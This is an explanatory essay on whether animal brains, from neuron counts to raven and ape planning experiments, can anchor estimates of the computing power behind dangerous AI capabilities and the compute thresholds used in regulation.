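# What Animal Cognition Shows About the Computing Power Needed for Dangerous AI Capabilities

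## Why animal brains are used to estimate the computing power AI needs

Brains are the only things besides computers that plan and solve problems, so animal brains can help us estimate how much computing these abilities take. The estimate depends heavily on which animal is used. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, yet the two species score similarly on some tests. Either brain size is a poor measure of how much computing a brain does, or some brains use their computing much more efficiently, or the tests miss most of what a chimpanzee can do.

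Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, used a task that other researchers had already run on apes. An animal learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube and is then given a transparent one. It fails the trial if it reaches straight for the food and hits the wall. Five ravens got every trial right, as chimpanzees had, although chimpanzee brains are about 25 times larger by volume. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted a broader set of tests built for apes and gave it to eight hand-raised ravens. The ravens came close to chimpanzees and orangutans on everything except keeping track of where food had moved.

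Comparisons like these matter to AI because forecasters and lawmakers both use computing power (compute) as a proxy for ability. A biological anchor is an estimate of the compute needed for powerful AI, based on a quantity in nature such as the computation a human brain performs. The best-known set is Ajeya Cotra's, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now calls its central forecast of the 2050s implausible. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to create an AI model above which a law or rule applies to that model. Both depend on capability per compute, or how much a system can do with a given amount of computation, staying fairly stable from one design to the next. If one design needs a thousandth of the computation another needs for the same ability (a difference of three orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a forecast based on the less efficient design will put powerful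 AI too late, and a threshold set for that design will miss dangerous models that use the more efficient one.

### Neurons, synapses and FLOP

A neuron is a cell specialised to send and receive signals. When someone touches a hot pan, neurons carry the signal from the fingertips to the spinal cord, and other neurons make the arm pull back. A synapse is a connection through which one neuron signals to another. Typically, an electrical spike runs down the first cell and releases chemicals into a narrow gap, and the chemicals make the second cell more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect changes with use. Such changes are a large part of what happens in a child's brain when the child learns to ride a bicycle.

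Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.2 on a pocket calculator is one FLOP. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, relates to FLOP as speed does to distance. A person who does one such multiplication every five seconds works at 0.2 FLOP/s. The V100, a computer chip that sold for roughly $10,000 in 2020, reaches about 10^14 FLOP/s, according to Carlsmith's 2020 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

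Running compute is the FLOP, or FLOP/s, that a finished model or a brain uses while it performs a task. Training compute is the total FLOP used to create the model. A phone that sorts photographs with a trained model uses only running compute. For the image classifier ResNet-152, Carlsmith gives about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and about 10^19 FLOP to train the model, a billion times more.

### From a neuron count to a dangerous model

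The reasoning that leads from an animal to a statement about AI risk has five links:

1. Count the neurons of an animal that has some ability.
2. Convert the count into the operations per second that the brain performs.
3. Infer the running compute of an AI model with equal ability.
4. Infer the compute needed to train that model.
5. Judge whether a model with that ability is dangerous.

Errors in the conversions multiply, so if three are each wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the final estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

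A neuron count is informative only if someone has also measured the animal's abilities, which is hard to do. Ravens and chimpanzees both scored 100% on the tube task, so the task cannot show which has better self-control. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2018) found that cats matched apes when the tubes were large but did worse when they were small, although tube size has little to do with self-control. Scores on test batteries are also hard to interpret. Four parrot species performed at chance on much the same battery that ravens did well on. Pika and colleagues suspect that upbringing explains part of the difference, since their ravens had been hand-raised by the people who tested them.

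Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, go further and doubt that there is a general quantity called cognition to measure. They argue that an animal's thinking is closely tied to its senses and its way of moving, that psychologists test other species for human traits, and that a single number such as brain size or neuron count cannot summarise how an animal thinks. They point to the primate cortex, where regions that process vision also take part in attention and working memory, so seeing cannot be clearly separated from thinking. This is a serious objection to the claim that a raven is as intelligent as a chimpanzee, but a much weaker objection to the narrower claim that an estimate of computing power needs, which is that a 14-gram brain is enough for the particular tasks ravens solve.

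The ratio between two animals' neuron counts can also depend on which neurons are counted. In mammals, most neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that researchers long thought only controlled movement. In birds, most are in the forebrain, as AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) explains. Comparing whole brains can therefore give quite a different ratio from comparing only the pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, which includes the cerebral cortex in mammals and its layerless counterpart in birds.

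Converting neurons into operations per second is less certain still, because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, and someone has to judge how much of it would reproduce whatever matters in a neuron's behaviour. For the human brain, Carlsmith finds figures from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, but warns readers not to rely on them heavily. One reason for caution is the difficulty of simulating even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

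Even if we knew exactly how much computing power the brain uses, we would not know how much an AI model of equal ability needs. Carlsmith notes that estimates based on the brain can show that a certain amount of computing power is enough, given the right software, but are little help in finding the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task may be nothing like the brain's way. An AI model might need far less computing power than the brain, or more, and it might need something other than FLOP, such as memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

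Training adds a different kind of uncertainty. Training a model means running it many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played about five million games against itself. The number of repetitions an ability takes depends on the data and the method, and the total compute falls over time as better methods let models reach the same performance with less, which is called algorithmic progress. Animals have no obvious equivalent of training compute. The ravens that Pika and colleagues tested did as well at four months old as at sixteen months, which looks like very little training. But a young raven's brain also owes its layout to hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and it is unclear how much of that history should count as training. Because legal compute thresholds count training compute, evidence from animal brains is relevant to them only through this rather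 weak comparison.

Finally, an ability is not necessarily dangerous. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking or help with making biological weapons. Ravens and chimpanzees have no such capabilities, and even a good score on the transparent-tube test doesn't show that an animal is partway to having them. An AI model can write expert code without a crow's skill at landing on a branch. Even if it made sense to say that a model matches some animal overall, we still wouldn't know which harms it could cause.

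### Ability per gram, per neuron and per operation

Popular accounts of clever birds usually make a claim about weight. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün puts birds whose brains weigh 10 grams roughly level with chimpanzees, whose brains weigh 400. Taken literally, that is a fortyfold advantage in ability per gram. It is easy to slide from there to the idea that birds compute forty times more efficiently, which does not follow. The quantities relate like this:

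ability per gram = ability per operation × operations per neuron × neurons per gram

Birds have many neurons per gram of brain, and that alone can make them do well on the left-hand side. A heavy brain makes flight harder, and AI Impacts reports that this pressure probably forced bird neurons to become smaller and more tightly packed. Pika and colleagues cite a finding that songbird and parrot brains hold about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size. Neurons are roughly the same size in large and small primate brains, so this difference in density would cut the raven's 25-fold disadvantage in brain volume to about a 12-fold disadvantage in neurons.

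Apart from how densely their neurons are packed, brains may also differ in capability per neuron, meaning how much an animal can do with a given number of neurons. One way to test for this is to compare a bird and a primate with about the same number of neurons. AI Impacts did this with two pairs of animals, a macaw and a squirrel monkey with a little over 3 billion neurons each, and a grey parrot and an owl monkey with about half as many. The group gave 83 people anonymised descriptions of how the four animals behave in the wild. The raters judged the two animals with more neurons to be more intelligent, mostly because those animals use tools, and favoured neither birds nor primates. Opinions about written descriptions are weak evidence, but the design is right because it varies the layout of the brain while keeping the number of neurons nearly constant.

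Neurons are not standard units of computation, though, because they differ in how many synapses they have and how often they fire. AI Impacts notes that neurons in the cerebrum also use about ten times as much energy as those in the cerebellum. If each of a raven's neurons handled 12 times as many operations per second as each of a chimpanzee's, the raven's remaining advantage would vanish. There is no particular reason to think they do, but neuron counts alone are not enough to rule it out, so capability per neuron is only a rough proxy for capability per unit of running compute. Of these measures, only capability per operation applies to AI, because data centres contain no brain tissue or living neurons.

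### How far birds, mammals and cephalopods are separate designs

We can learn about designs in general by comparing species only to the extent that those designs evolved separately. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Since then, mammals have evolved the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers, while birds have evolved a pallium in which the neurons mostly form clusters. Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 traced how these structures develop in embryos. According to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025), the neurons that process sensory information in the two groups arise in different places, at different times and with different sets of genes, but form circuits that do similar work.

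The independence is partial. Birds have kept most of the inhibitory neurons (cells that quieten other cells) that vertebrates generally share. Quanta Magazine describes another study, which found that mice, chickens and humans share stretches of DNA that influence how these brain regions develop. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, from September 2026, concludes that the common ancestor probably had all the main divisions of the pallium.

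Birds and mammals have also converged on similar solutions. Ruhr University Bochum's *What Makes Birds So Smart?* lists four: many neurons in the areas that matter most for cognition, a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dopamine system that gives feedback on how well decisions turned out, and similar working memory. They may have converged because few other arrangements would work, or because their shared starting material steered them the same way. In the second case, their similar efficiency is weak evidence about a design with a different starting point.

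Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, are a harder test. An octopus has a central brain between its eyes and a nerve cord in each arm (*Embryonic development of a centralised brain in coleoid cephalopods*). Its lineage split from that of vertebrates at around the time of the last common ancestor of all animals with two-sided bodies. Estimates of when that ancestor lived differ by about 100 million years. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* puts it at 569 to 582 million years ago, while *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) gives central estimates of 667 to 692 million years ago.

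Much of the disagreement is about whether a lack of animal fossils in old rocks shows that animals did not yet exist. Geneticists date a split between lineages by counting the genetic differences that have built up since, and to calibrate this method they need a date before which the animals did not exist. Some recent work takes that date from Chinese deposits about 590 million years old, which preserve soft tissue well and contain no definite animals. Lole Durbin and colleagues looked at similar deposits in Mongolia from a time when animals certainly existed, found no definite animals there either, and concluded that the Chinese deposits are not a safe limit. The older dates look better supported for now.

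On either dating, the octopus lineage has been evolving separately from ours for far longer than the bird lineage has. But *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* argues that neurons with synapses are older than the split between vertebrates and cephalopods, and that the common ancestor probably had a centralised nervous system of some kind. Ravens, chimpanzees and octopuses therefore share the same basic component, the neuron, and differ only in how their neurons are arranged. AI models use a different component as well, so the differences in efficiency among animals may understate the differences that are possible among machines.

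## Counts of neurons, synapses and energy use across species

Most neuron counts used to compare birds with apes come from the isotropic fractionator, a method Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. In the older method, stereology, researchers count cells at sampled spots in thin slices of brain and scale up by volume. Stereology works well in small, uniform regions but is less reliable over a whole brain, because neuron density varies and a few unrepresentative samples can distort the total. The fractionator avoids this problem by turning the tissue into a nearly uniform liquid.

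Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it on an animal that Icelandic whalers had caught. They worked like this:

1. Cut the brain into its main parts, cut those into blocks and weigh each block. The cortex of the right hemisphere alone made 148 blocks.
2. Grind each block in detergent. This breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei, the compartments that hold the DNA, floating in the liquid.
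3. Add a dye that makes DNA glow, shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count the nuclei in four tiny samples under a microscope.
4. Multiply the average count per millilitre by the volume of the liquid, which gives the number of cells in the block.
5. Stain another sample with an antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, check at least 500 nuclei, and multiply the number of cells by the share that took the stain.

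Suppose 100-nanolitre samples hold 100 nuclei on average. Each millilitre then holds a million nuclei, and 50 millilitres hold 50 million. If 40% of the nuclei take the neuron stain, the block had 20 million neurons.

The method assumes that every cell has exactly one nucleus, as *Use of flow cytometry for high-throughput cell population estimates in brain tissue* notes. Some neurons also fail to take the stain. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* gives the mitral cells of the olfactory bulb as an example, but treats them as too few to affect the totals for large regions. Birds pose another problem because their red blood cells, unlike those of mammals, have nuclei. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, had to identify these nuclei by eye, which they found fairly easy because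 the nuclei are long and oval.

Chance also affects the counts. In the whale's cortical grey matter only about one cell in 19 was a neuron, so a sample of 500 nuclei would contain about 27 neurons, and the figure for a single block could easily be off by a fifth. These random errors mostly cancel out over 148 blocks, but an error in the same direction in every block does not.

The small number of animals is a more obvious weakness. Ströckens and colleagues studied four birds of each species. The whale count comes from doubling the count for the right half of one adult male's brain. The human total is also in dispute. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that nobody can properly justify the usual figure of 86 billion neurons and that estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the figure against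 criticism of its small sample. The dispute hardly matters for comparisons between distant species, because a human with 61 billion neurons would still have 28 times as many as a raven.

Changing the counting method can make a much larger difference. The stereological estimate for the minke whale's cortex was 12.8 billion neurons, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found 3.2 billion, a quarter as many. Stereology had also given one species of pilot whale more than 37 billion, over twice the human figure, and *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit dive times* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019) reported more cortical neurons in the killer whale than in any other mammal. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the earlier researchers sampled too little tissue. Their own count is more believable for the minke whale because it fits the trend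 among the whale's hoofed relatives on land. It doesn't settle the question for all whales, since a fractionator count of the short-finned pilot whale comes to nearly 12 billion.

### Which animals have the most neurons

In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Olkowicz and colleagues used the fractionator to count neurons in 28 species of bird. They found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates of equal brain mass, and that parrots and corvids (the crow family) have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium.

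The table gives counts for some of the species that come up most often in this debate. Most of the brain masses are rounded typical values.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the pallium | Share in the pallium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | about 14 g | 2.17 billion | 1.20 billion | 55% |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | about 20 g | 3.14 billion | 1.92 billion | 61% |
| Grey parrot | about 9 g | 1.57 billion | 0.85 billion | 54% |
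| Squirrel monkey | about 30 g | 3.25 billion | 1.34 billion | 41% |
| Rhesus macaque | about 90 g | 6.38 billion | 1.71 billion | 27% |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 28 billion | 7.4 billion | 26% |
| African elephant | about 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 2% |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion | 5.5% |
| Human | about 1,400 g | 86 billion | 16 billion | 19% |
| Octopus | – | about 0.5 billion, including the arms | no pallium | – |
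| Honeybee | about 0.001 g | 0.6 to 1 million | no pallium | – |

The ranking of species depends on whether we count neurons in the whole brain or only in the cortex. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human but only about a third as many in the cortex. Nearly all its other neurons are in the cerebellum. A minke whale has twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee but less than half as many in the cortex. It has about 17 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, compared with an average of four in mammals. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that this high ratio might be related to the very low-pitched sounds these whales use to communicate.

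Birds have more neurons in the pallium, relative to the cerebellum, than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that for each neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, songbirds about one and mammals only 0.26. However, some published figures for the pallium's share of neurons are too high. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) gives 78% for songbirds, which is hard to reconcile with the 55% for ravens, which are songbirds.

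### Packing density and what it leaves unexplained

Dividing the number of neurons by the mass of the brain gives the packing density. Scientific American uses the macaw and the squirrel monkey as its example:

- macaw: 3.14 billion ÷ 20 g ≈ 157 million neurons per gram
- squirrel monkey: 3.25 billion ÷ 30 g ≈ 108 million per gram
- human: 86 billion ÷ 1,400 g ≈ 61 million per gram

If a macaw and a squirrel monkey were equally able, the macaw would have about 1.5 times as much ability per gram of brain as the monkey, but almost exactly the same ability per neuron. The difference per gram would come entirely from the macaw's more densely packed neurons. A human brain with its neurons packed as densely as the macaw's would weigh about 550 grams.

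Part of the human figure is an effect of size, because larger brains tend to have fewer neurons per gram. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues describe brain mass as proportional to the number of neurons raised to a power. The exponent is 1.13 for primates, so ten times as many neurons come with about 13.5 times the brain mass. It is 1.29 for other mammals, so the same increase comes with nearly 20 times the mass. A whale can therefore have almost twice the brain mass of a human but two-thirds of the neurons.

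The factor of two that Olkowicz and colleagues found is also an average, and some pairs of species fall well above or below it. A rook has 2.4 times as many neurons as a marmoset, though their brains weigh the same. A macaw has about 1.4 times as many as a squirrel monkey after adjusting for brain size. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compiled counts for 251 species of reptile, bird and mammal. One line relating neuron number to brain size fit monkeys and apes together with songbirds, parrots, owls, falcons and hawks. Chickens, ducks and ostriches grouped with the remaining mammals, whose neurons are less densely packed.

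For the raven and the chimpanzee, the comparison that started all this, packing explains part of the gap but not the whole of it. The chimpanzee's brain weighs about 29 times as much. Raven tissue holds 2.2 times as many neurons per gram, and the share of neurons in the pallium is 2.1 times as large, so the chimpanzee's lead in pallial neurons is

29 ÷ 2.2 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 6.

If the two animals really are equally able, the raven has 29 times the chimpanzee's ability per gram of brain, 13 times per neuron and six times per pallial neuron. A sixfold difference would be worth knowing about, but it is less than one order of magnitude.

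Some researchers would narrow the gap further by counting only associative neurons, which lie between the senses and the muscles and combine information from different sources. Ströckens and colleagues tested this idea on crows and ostriches. The ostrich has the largest brain of any living bird but is not known for its intelligence. Its pallium weighs more than three times as much as a crow's but has no more neurons than a crow's and fewer than a rook's. In the mesopallium and nidopallium, the two mainly associative areas, the three corvid species had roughly twice as many neurons as the ostrich or more. The rook had about 330 million per hemisphere, the ostrich 124 million and the pigeon 31 million.

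Güntürkün and colleagues add that the corvid figure is roughly the same as the number of neurons in a chimpanzee's prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead involved in planning and self-control. On that count, the raven's advantage per neuron would disappear. They concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, because chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex. Another risk is choosing ever smaller regions until the numbers match, so the choice needs support from evidence on which neurons matter for which abilities. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes as equivocal the evidence that neuron counts predict ability at all.

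### Is a neuron a constant unit?

All of these ratios treat neurons as equivalent, which is false even within a single brain. Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny granule cells with only a handful of inputs each, while a large cell in the cortex receives thousands. In the minke whale, a milligram of cerebellum holds about 130,000 neurons and a milligram of cortex about 1,500. Whole-brain totals add cerebellar and cortical neurons together, which is one reason to prefer pallial counts when asking about problem-solving, although the cerebellum does take part in cognition. Kverková and colleagues found that birds have 45 times as many neurons in the cerebellum as reptiles of the same body mass, and mammals 69 times as many. These increases are much larger than those in the forebrain.

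Adjusting neuron counts for the number of synapses per neuron would make sense, since it matters for converting brains into FLOP/s, but the data are poor. Commonly quoted totals work out at about 25 synapses per neuron for the roundworm *C. elegans*, 1,000 for a honeybee, 1,700 for a human and 14,000 for a mouse. These totals are weak evidence that a mouse's neurons are eight times as well connected as ours, because the same set gives the rat less than half as many synapses as the mouse, despite nearly three times as many neurons. Differences in how researchers sampled the tissue and scaled up their counts probably account for much of this. Researchers have traced the worm's wiring connection by connection, so we know it is sparse, but the totals for the larger animals are too rough to correct a sixfold or thirteenfold ratio between species.

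Energy use is easier to measure. Neurons spend much of their energy on signalling, so a neuron that uses more glucose is probably signalling more. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, estimated that average glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans.

Birds are an exception to this pattern. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, injected pigeons with radioactive glucose and tracked its uptake by PET. In awake pigeons, 100 grams of brain tissue used about 27 micromoles of glucose per minute. At about 147 million neurons per gram, each neuron used 1.86 billionths of a micromole per minute, a third of the mammalian average. Mammalian data would suggest higher use per neuron in birds, because birds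 keep more of their neurons in the pallium, part of the cerebrum, and a mammalian neuron uses far more energy in the cerebrum than in the cerebellum.

Von Eugen and colleagues interpret the low fuel use of pigeon neurons as greater efficiency, with the same signalling for less fuel. But PET scans measure fuel use, not signalling, so the neurons might instead signal less. Their small size explains some of the difference. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022), Güntürkün, who worked on the study, says that size cannot explain all of it, and that warmer bodies may contribute along with factors nobody has identified. Bird brains run at 40 to 42 °C, against 36 to 37 °C in mammals such as rats and humans. Warmth reduces the energy each electrical spike uses and makes neurons faster, so a bird's neuron could perform somewhat more operations per second than a mammal's.

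If each raven neuron did only "somewhat more" computation than a chimpanzee neuron, that would probably not close the gap between the two species. Each raven neuron would have to do 13 times as much. If raven neurons use as little glucose as pigeon neurons, they would also have to do it on a third of the glucose, which means nearly 40 times as many operations for the same energy. Nobody has made these measurements in ravens, and the one-third figure is based on an average for mammals, not on chimpanzees. Still, the glucose data make it more likely that the raven's brain performs less computation than the chimpanzee's, and that something other than more computation per neuron explains its results on the tests both species have taken.

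### How the pallium of a bird differs from that of a mammal

Wiring is one candidate. The hyperpallium, which is the upper part of a bird's clustered pallium, develops from the same part of the embryo as the layered neocortex of mammals. Most of the rest of the pallium forms a large ridge that bulges up from below and has no obvious counterpart in mammals.

The contrast between clusters of neurons in birds and layers in mammals is weaker than anatomists once thought. Güntürkün and colleagues describe work with polarised light and tracer dyes that revealed layers and columns throughout the sensory areas of the bird pallium, which make up more than half its volume. The small circuits that repeat across these areas are nearly identical in pigeons and barn owls, and much like those of the mammalian cortex. However, the layer that receives signals from the senses gets heavy feedback from other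 layers in birds and only a little in mammals. The bird pallium's associative areas, on which a crow's problem-solving depends most, have no layers, so complex cognition evidently does not require them.

Biologists have long argued over which parts of bird and mammal brains correspond. Some match regions by their position in the embryo and others by the types of cell they contain, and the two approaches often give different answers. For example, the genes that guide development in songbird neurons from the ridge resemble those in the mammalian ventral pallium, which is not neocortex. But the genes behind the same neurons' everyday activity resemble those in cortical neurons. The 2025 embryo studies in *Science* are also consistent with different origins leading to similar results.

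Güntürkün and colleagues think that complex cognition may need all four features on which birds and mammals have converged. The first is a large number of associative neurons, for which they rely on the evidence from crows and ostriches. The bird version of the prefrontal cortex is a cluster at the back of the pallium called the nidopallium caudolaterale, or NCL. Its neurons respond to abstract rules, categories such as "long" and "short", and numbers, including zero.

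Within the pallium, the supply of dopamine is densest in the NCL in birds and in the prefrontal cortex in mammals. When monkeys hold something in working memory for a few seconds, prefrontal activity looks steady if researchers average many trials, but on any single trial it comes in short bursts. Recordings from the NCL of crows show much the same bursts.

Güntürkün and colleagues call the list speculative, and they illustrate all four items with the pigeon brain. Pigeons can learn hard tasks, but they need more trials than corvids do, and more examples before they grasp an abstract rule. The general plan therefore cannot explain why crows are cleverer than pigeons. The tenfold difference in associative neurons between rooks and pigeons is a better candidate. If that is the explanation, scale matters a great deal once the plan is in place, at least among birds.

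It is also uncertain how separately the features evolved. Crocodiles, the closest living relatives of birds, have a tiny NCL with a dense supply of dopamine, so part of the arrangement is probably older than birds. And at least one important mental ability, memory, does not seem to depend on machinery that birds and mammals share. During sleep, mammals consolidate memories through an exchange between the hippocampus and the cortex, marked by characteristic rhythms. Güntürkün and colleagues report that birds lack several of those rhythms and the connection from the hippocampus to the prefrontal area. Yet birds that hide food are among the best animals known at remembering where they put it.

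## Experiments comparing crows and parrots with apes

Some of the early evidence that birds can plan came from species that hide food. Scrub-jays, for example, store food in places where they will need that type of food the next morning. Critics replied that this might be a specialised hoarding instinct rather than a general ability to think ahead. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tried to avoid this objection in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* by testing ravens on using tools and trading with people, which ravens do not normally do in the wild.

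### Ravens choosing tools and tokens

Five hand-raised adult ravens took part, four in each task. In the tool task, the birds first learned that putting a stone into a box released food. In the bartering task, they practised handing a bottle cap to a person in exchange for food, 35 times each. They also learned that certain other objects were useless. A trial then went like this:

1. The raven picks one object from a tray that holds the stone or the bottle cap along with three useless objects. The box and the trading partner are both absent.
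2. Fifteen minutes pass.
3. The box or the trading partner appears in a different place, and the raven can use the object if it has kept it.

In later versions of the experiment, the delay was 17 hours, or the tray also held a piece of food. The raven could eat this food at once, but only if it gave up the stone or cap, which would have brought it better food later.

| Version | Chose the stone | Chose the bottle cap | Expected by chance |
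|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 | 25% |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 | 25% |
| 15-minute delay, food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 | 20% |
| No delay, food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 | 20% |

The ravens did not always use the items they had picked. In the first version, they used the stone 43 of the 50 times they picked it, and traded 111 of their 143 bottle caps. One female worked out in her ninth trial how to open the box without the stone, which disqualified her from the later tool tests.

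Kabadayi and Osvath compared these scores with published results for apes. They judged the ravens at least as good as apes at the tool tasks, and better at bartering than orangutans, bonobos and especially chimpanzees. Monkeys had failed similar tasks.

Several of the ravens' scores are at or near the maximum, so a cleverer animal could not have done noticeably better. The version with both a delay and food on the tray is more informative, because individual ravens' scores ranged from 7 to 12 correct choices in 14 trials. Each raven beat chance in every experiment it took part in, so luck is not a good explanation, and the results are enough to show that a raven's brain can manage the task. But four birds are too few to show how ravens in general compare with apes in general.

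### Planning or learned associations?

In *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, Hampton (2019) denies that the experiment demonstrated planning. The main alternative explanation is associative learning, in which an animal comes to value an object because rewards have followed it. A raven that has earned food with a bottle cap 35 times may pick it up because the cap has become attractive, without thinking about the person who will arrive later.

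Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, put this idea into a computer model and ran 500 simulated animals through the experiment. The model stores a value *v* for each action towards each thing, and updates it after every experience:

change in *v* = 0.2 × (*u* + *w* − *v*)

Here *u* is the inborn value of the action's result, and *w* is the value that result has acquired through experience. A corresponding rule updates *w*. The better food has an inborn value of 6, and the piece of food on the tray has an inborn value of 2.

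Suppose a person waiting to trade starts with an acquired value of zero. The first successful trade raises it to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, the second to 2.16, and later trades bring it close to 6. Picking up the bottle cap leads to the waiting person, so it gains value too. After 35 trades, picking up the cap is worth nearly three times as much as taking the food on the tray. The simulated raven therefore usually passes up the food, although the model includes no mechanism for imagining the future.

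The simulation reproduced the main pattern in the ravens' choices. Scores were high at first, fell when the tray held food and the bird had to wait, and were nearly perfect when it did not have to wait. A simpler model without *w* failed to reproduce this pattern because it could not learn to value an action that brings no immediate food. Even with *w*, simulated birds in the bartering task almost never took the food on the tray, whereas real ravens took it in 15 of 56 trials.

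Kabadayi and Osvath had anticipated the objection that the birds were just repeating a rewarded habit. They pointed to the first trial of each task, before any choice from the tray had been rewarded. All eight first choices were correct, and in six cases the raven went on to use the object. These results count against the idea that the birds learned the solution during the test, but not against Lind's account, in which earlier training had already made the stone and bottle cap valuable to them.

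Part of the disagreement is about what planning means. *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018), a reply to critics, defines it as making decisions about futures the animal cannot currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind's simulated ravens meet that definition. To find out whether real ravens do anything more, Lind suggests withholding rewards during the test so that they cannot keep learning from it.

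The same doubt applies to apes. *Great apes can defer exchange* found that chimpanzees and orangutans could save an object and trade it later, but it concedes that heavy training might explain why they picked the right object. Lind also simulated Mulcahy and Call's 2006 experiment with orangutans and bonobos. The simulated apes did worse than the simulated ravens, as the real ones had, although both simulations used the same learning rule. The simulated ravens did better because they had more training and had learned in advance which objects were useless, so the real ravens' lead may also be due to a difference in preparation.

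If Lind is right, ravens and apes still perform equally well on this task, but we can learn much less about computing power from their scores. The model of the tool task needs at most 36 stored numbers, and someone with a pocket calculator could do the updates. Seeing the stone and carrying it would take far more computation than choosing it. A chimpanzee has six times as many neurons in the pallium as a raven, but a task like this gives it little chance to benefit from them.

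### A test battery built for apes

A broad set of tests should be harder to pass with one learned trick. The Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Herrmann and colleagues designed to compare apes with human children, is the most comprehensive set available for non-human primates, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Pika and colleagues gave eight ravens 15 tasks adapted from it. In one, the experimenter shook one of two closed cups, and the bird had to work out from a rattle, or from silence, which cup held a peanut. In another, the bird watched the experimenter try and fail to reach one of two cups, and had to infer that it held food. One raven stopped cooperating after the first round of tests.

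Pika and colleagues' statistical model also estimates the size of the differences. If a raven has a 50% chance of getting an item right in a spatial task, such as following a cup as it changes places with another, a chimpanzee would have about an 82% chance and an orangutan about 72%. If the raven has the same 50% chance in a task about causes, such as the rattling cup, the chimpanzee would have a 59% chance.

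That smaller gap could be due to chance, but the margin of error runs from a slight advantage for ravens to odds of success two and a half times as high for chimpanzees. The species may be equal, or the sample may have been too small to show a moderate difference.

The ravens' poor spatial scores are odd, because wild ravens hide food and steal from each other's stores. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food. This is possible, but the researchers did not test it, and the experimenter handled the food in the other tasks too.

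Parrots did much worse. *Primate cognition test battery in parrots* (Krasheninnikova, Berardi and colleagues, 2019) reports that four species performed at chance level throughout. According to the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, the 37 birds tested were 29 macaws of three species and eight African grey parrots. Chimpanzees did better than the parrots on the physical tasks but not on the social ones.

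Neuron counts do not predict this result. The blue-and-yellow macaw, a close relative of two of the species tested, has more neurons in its pallium than the raven. If performance on the battery depended mainly on neuron count, the macaws should have done at least as well as the ravens.

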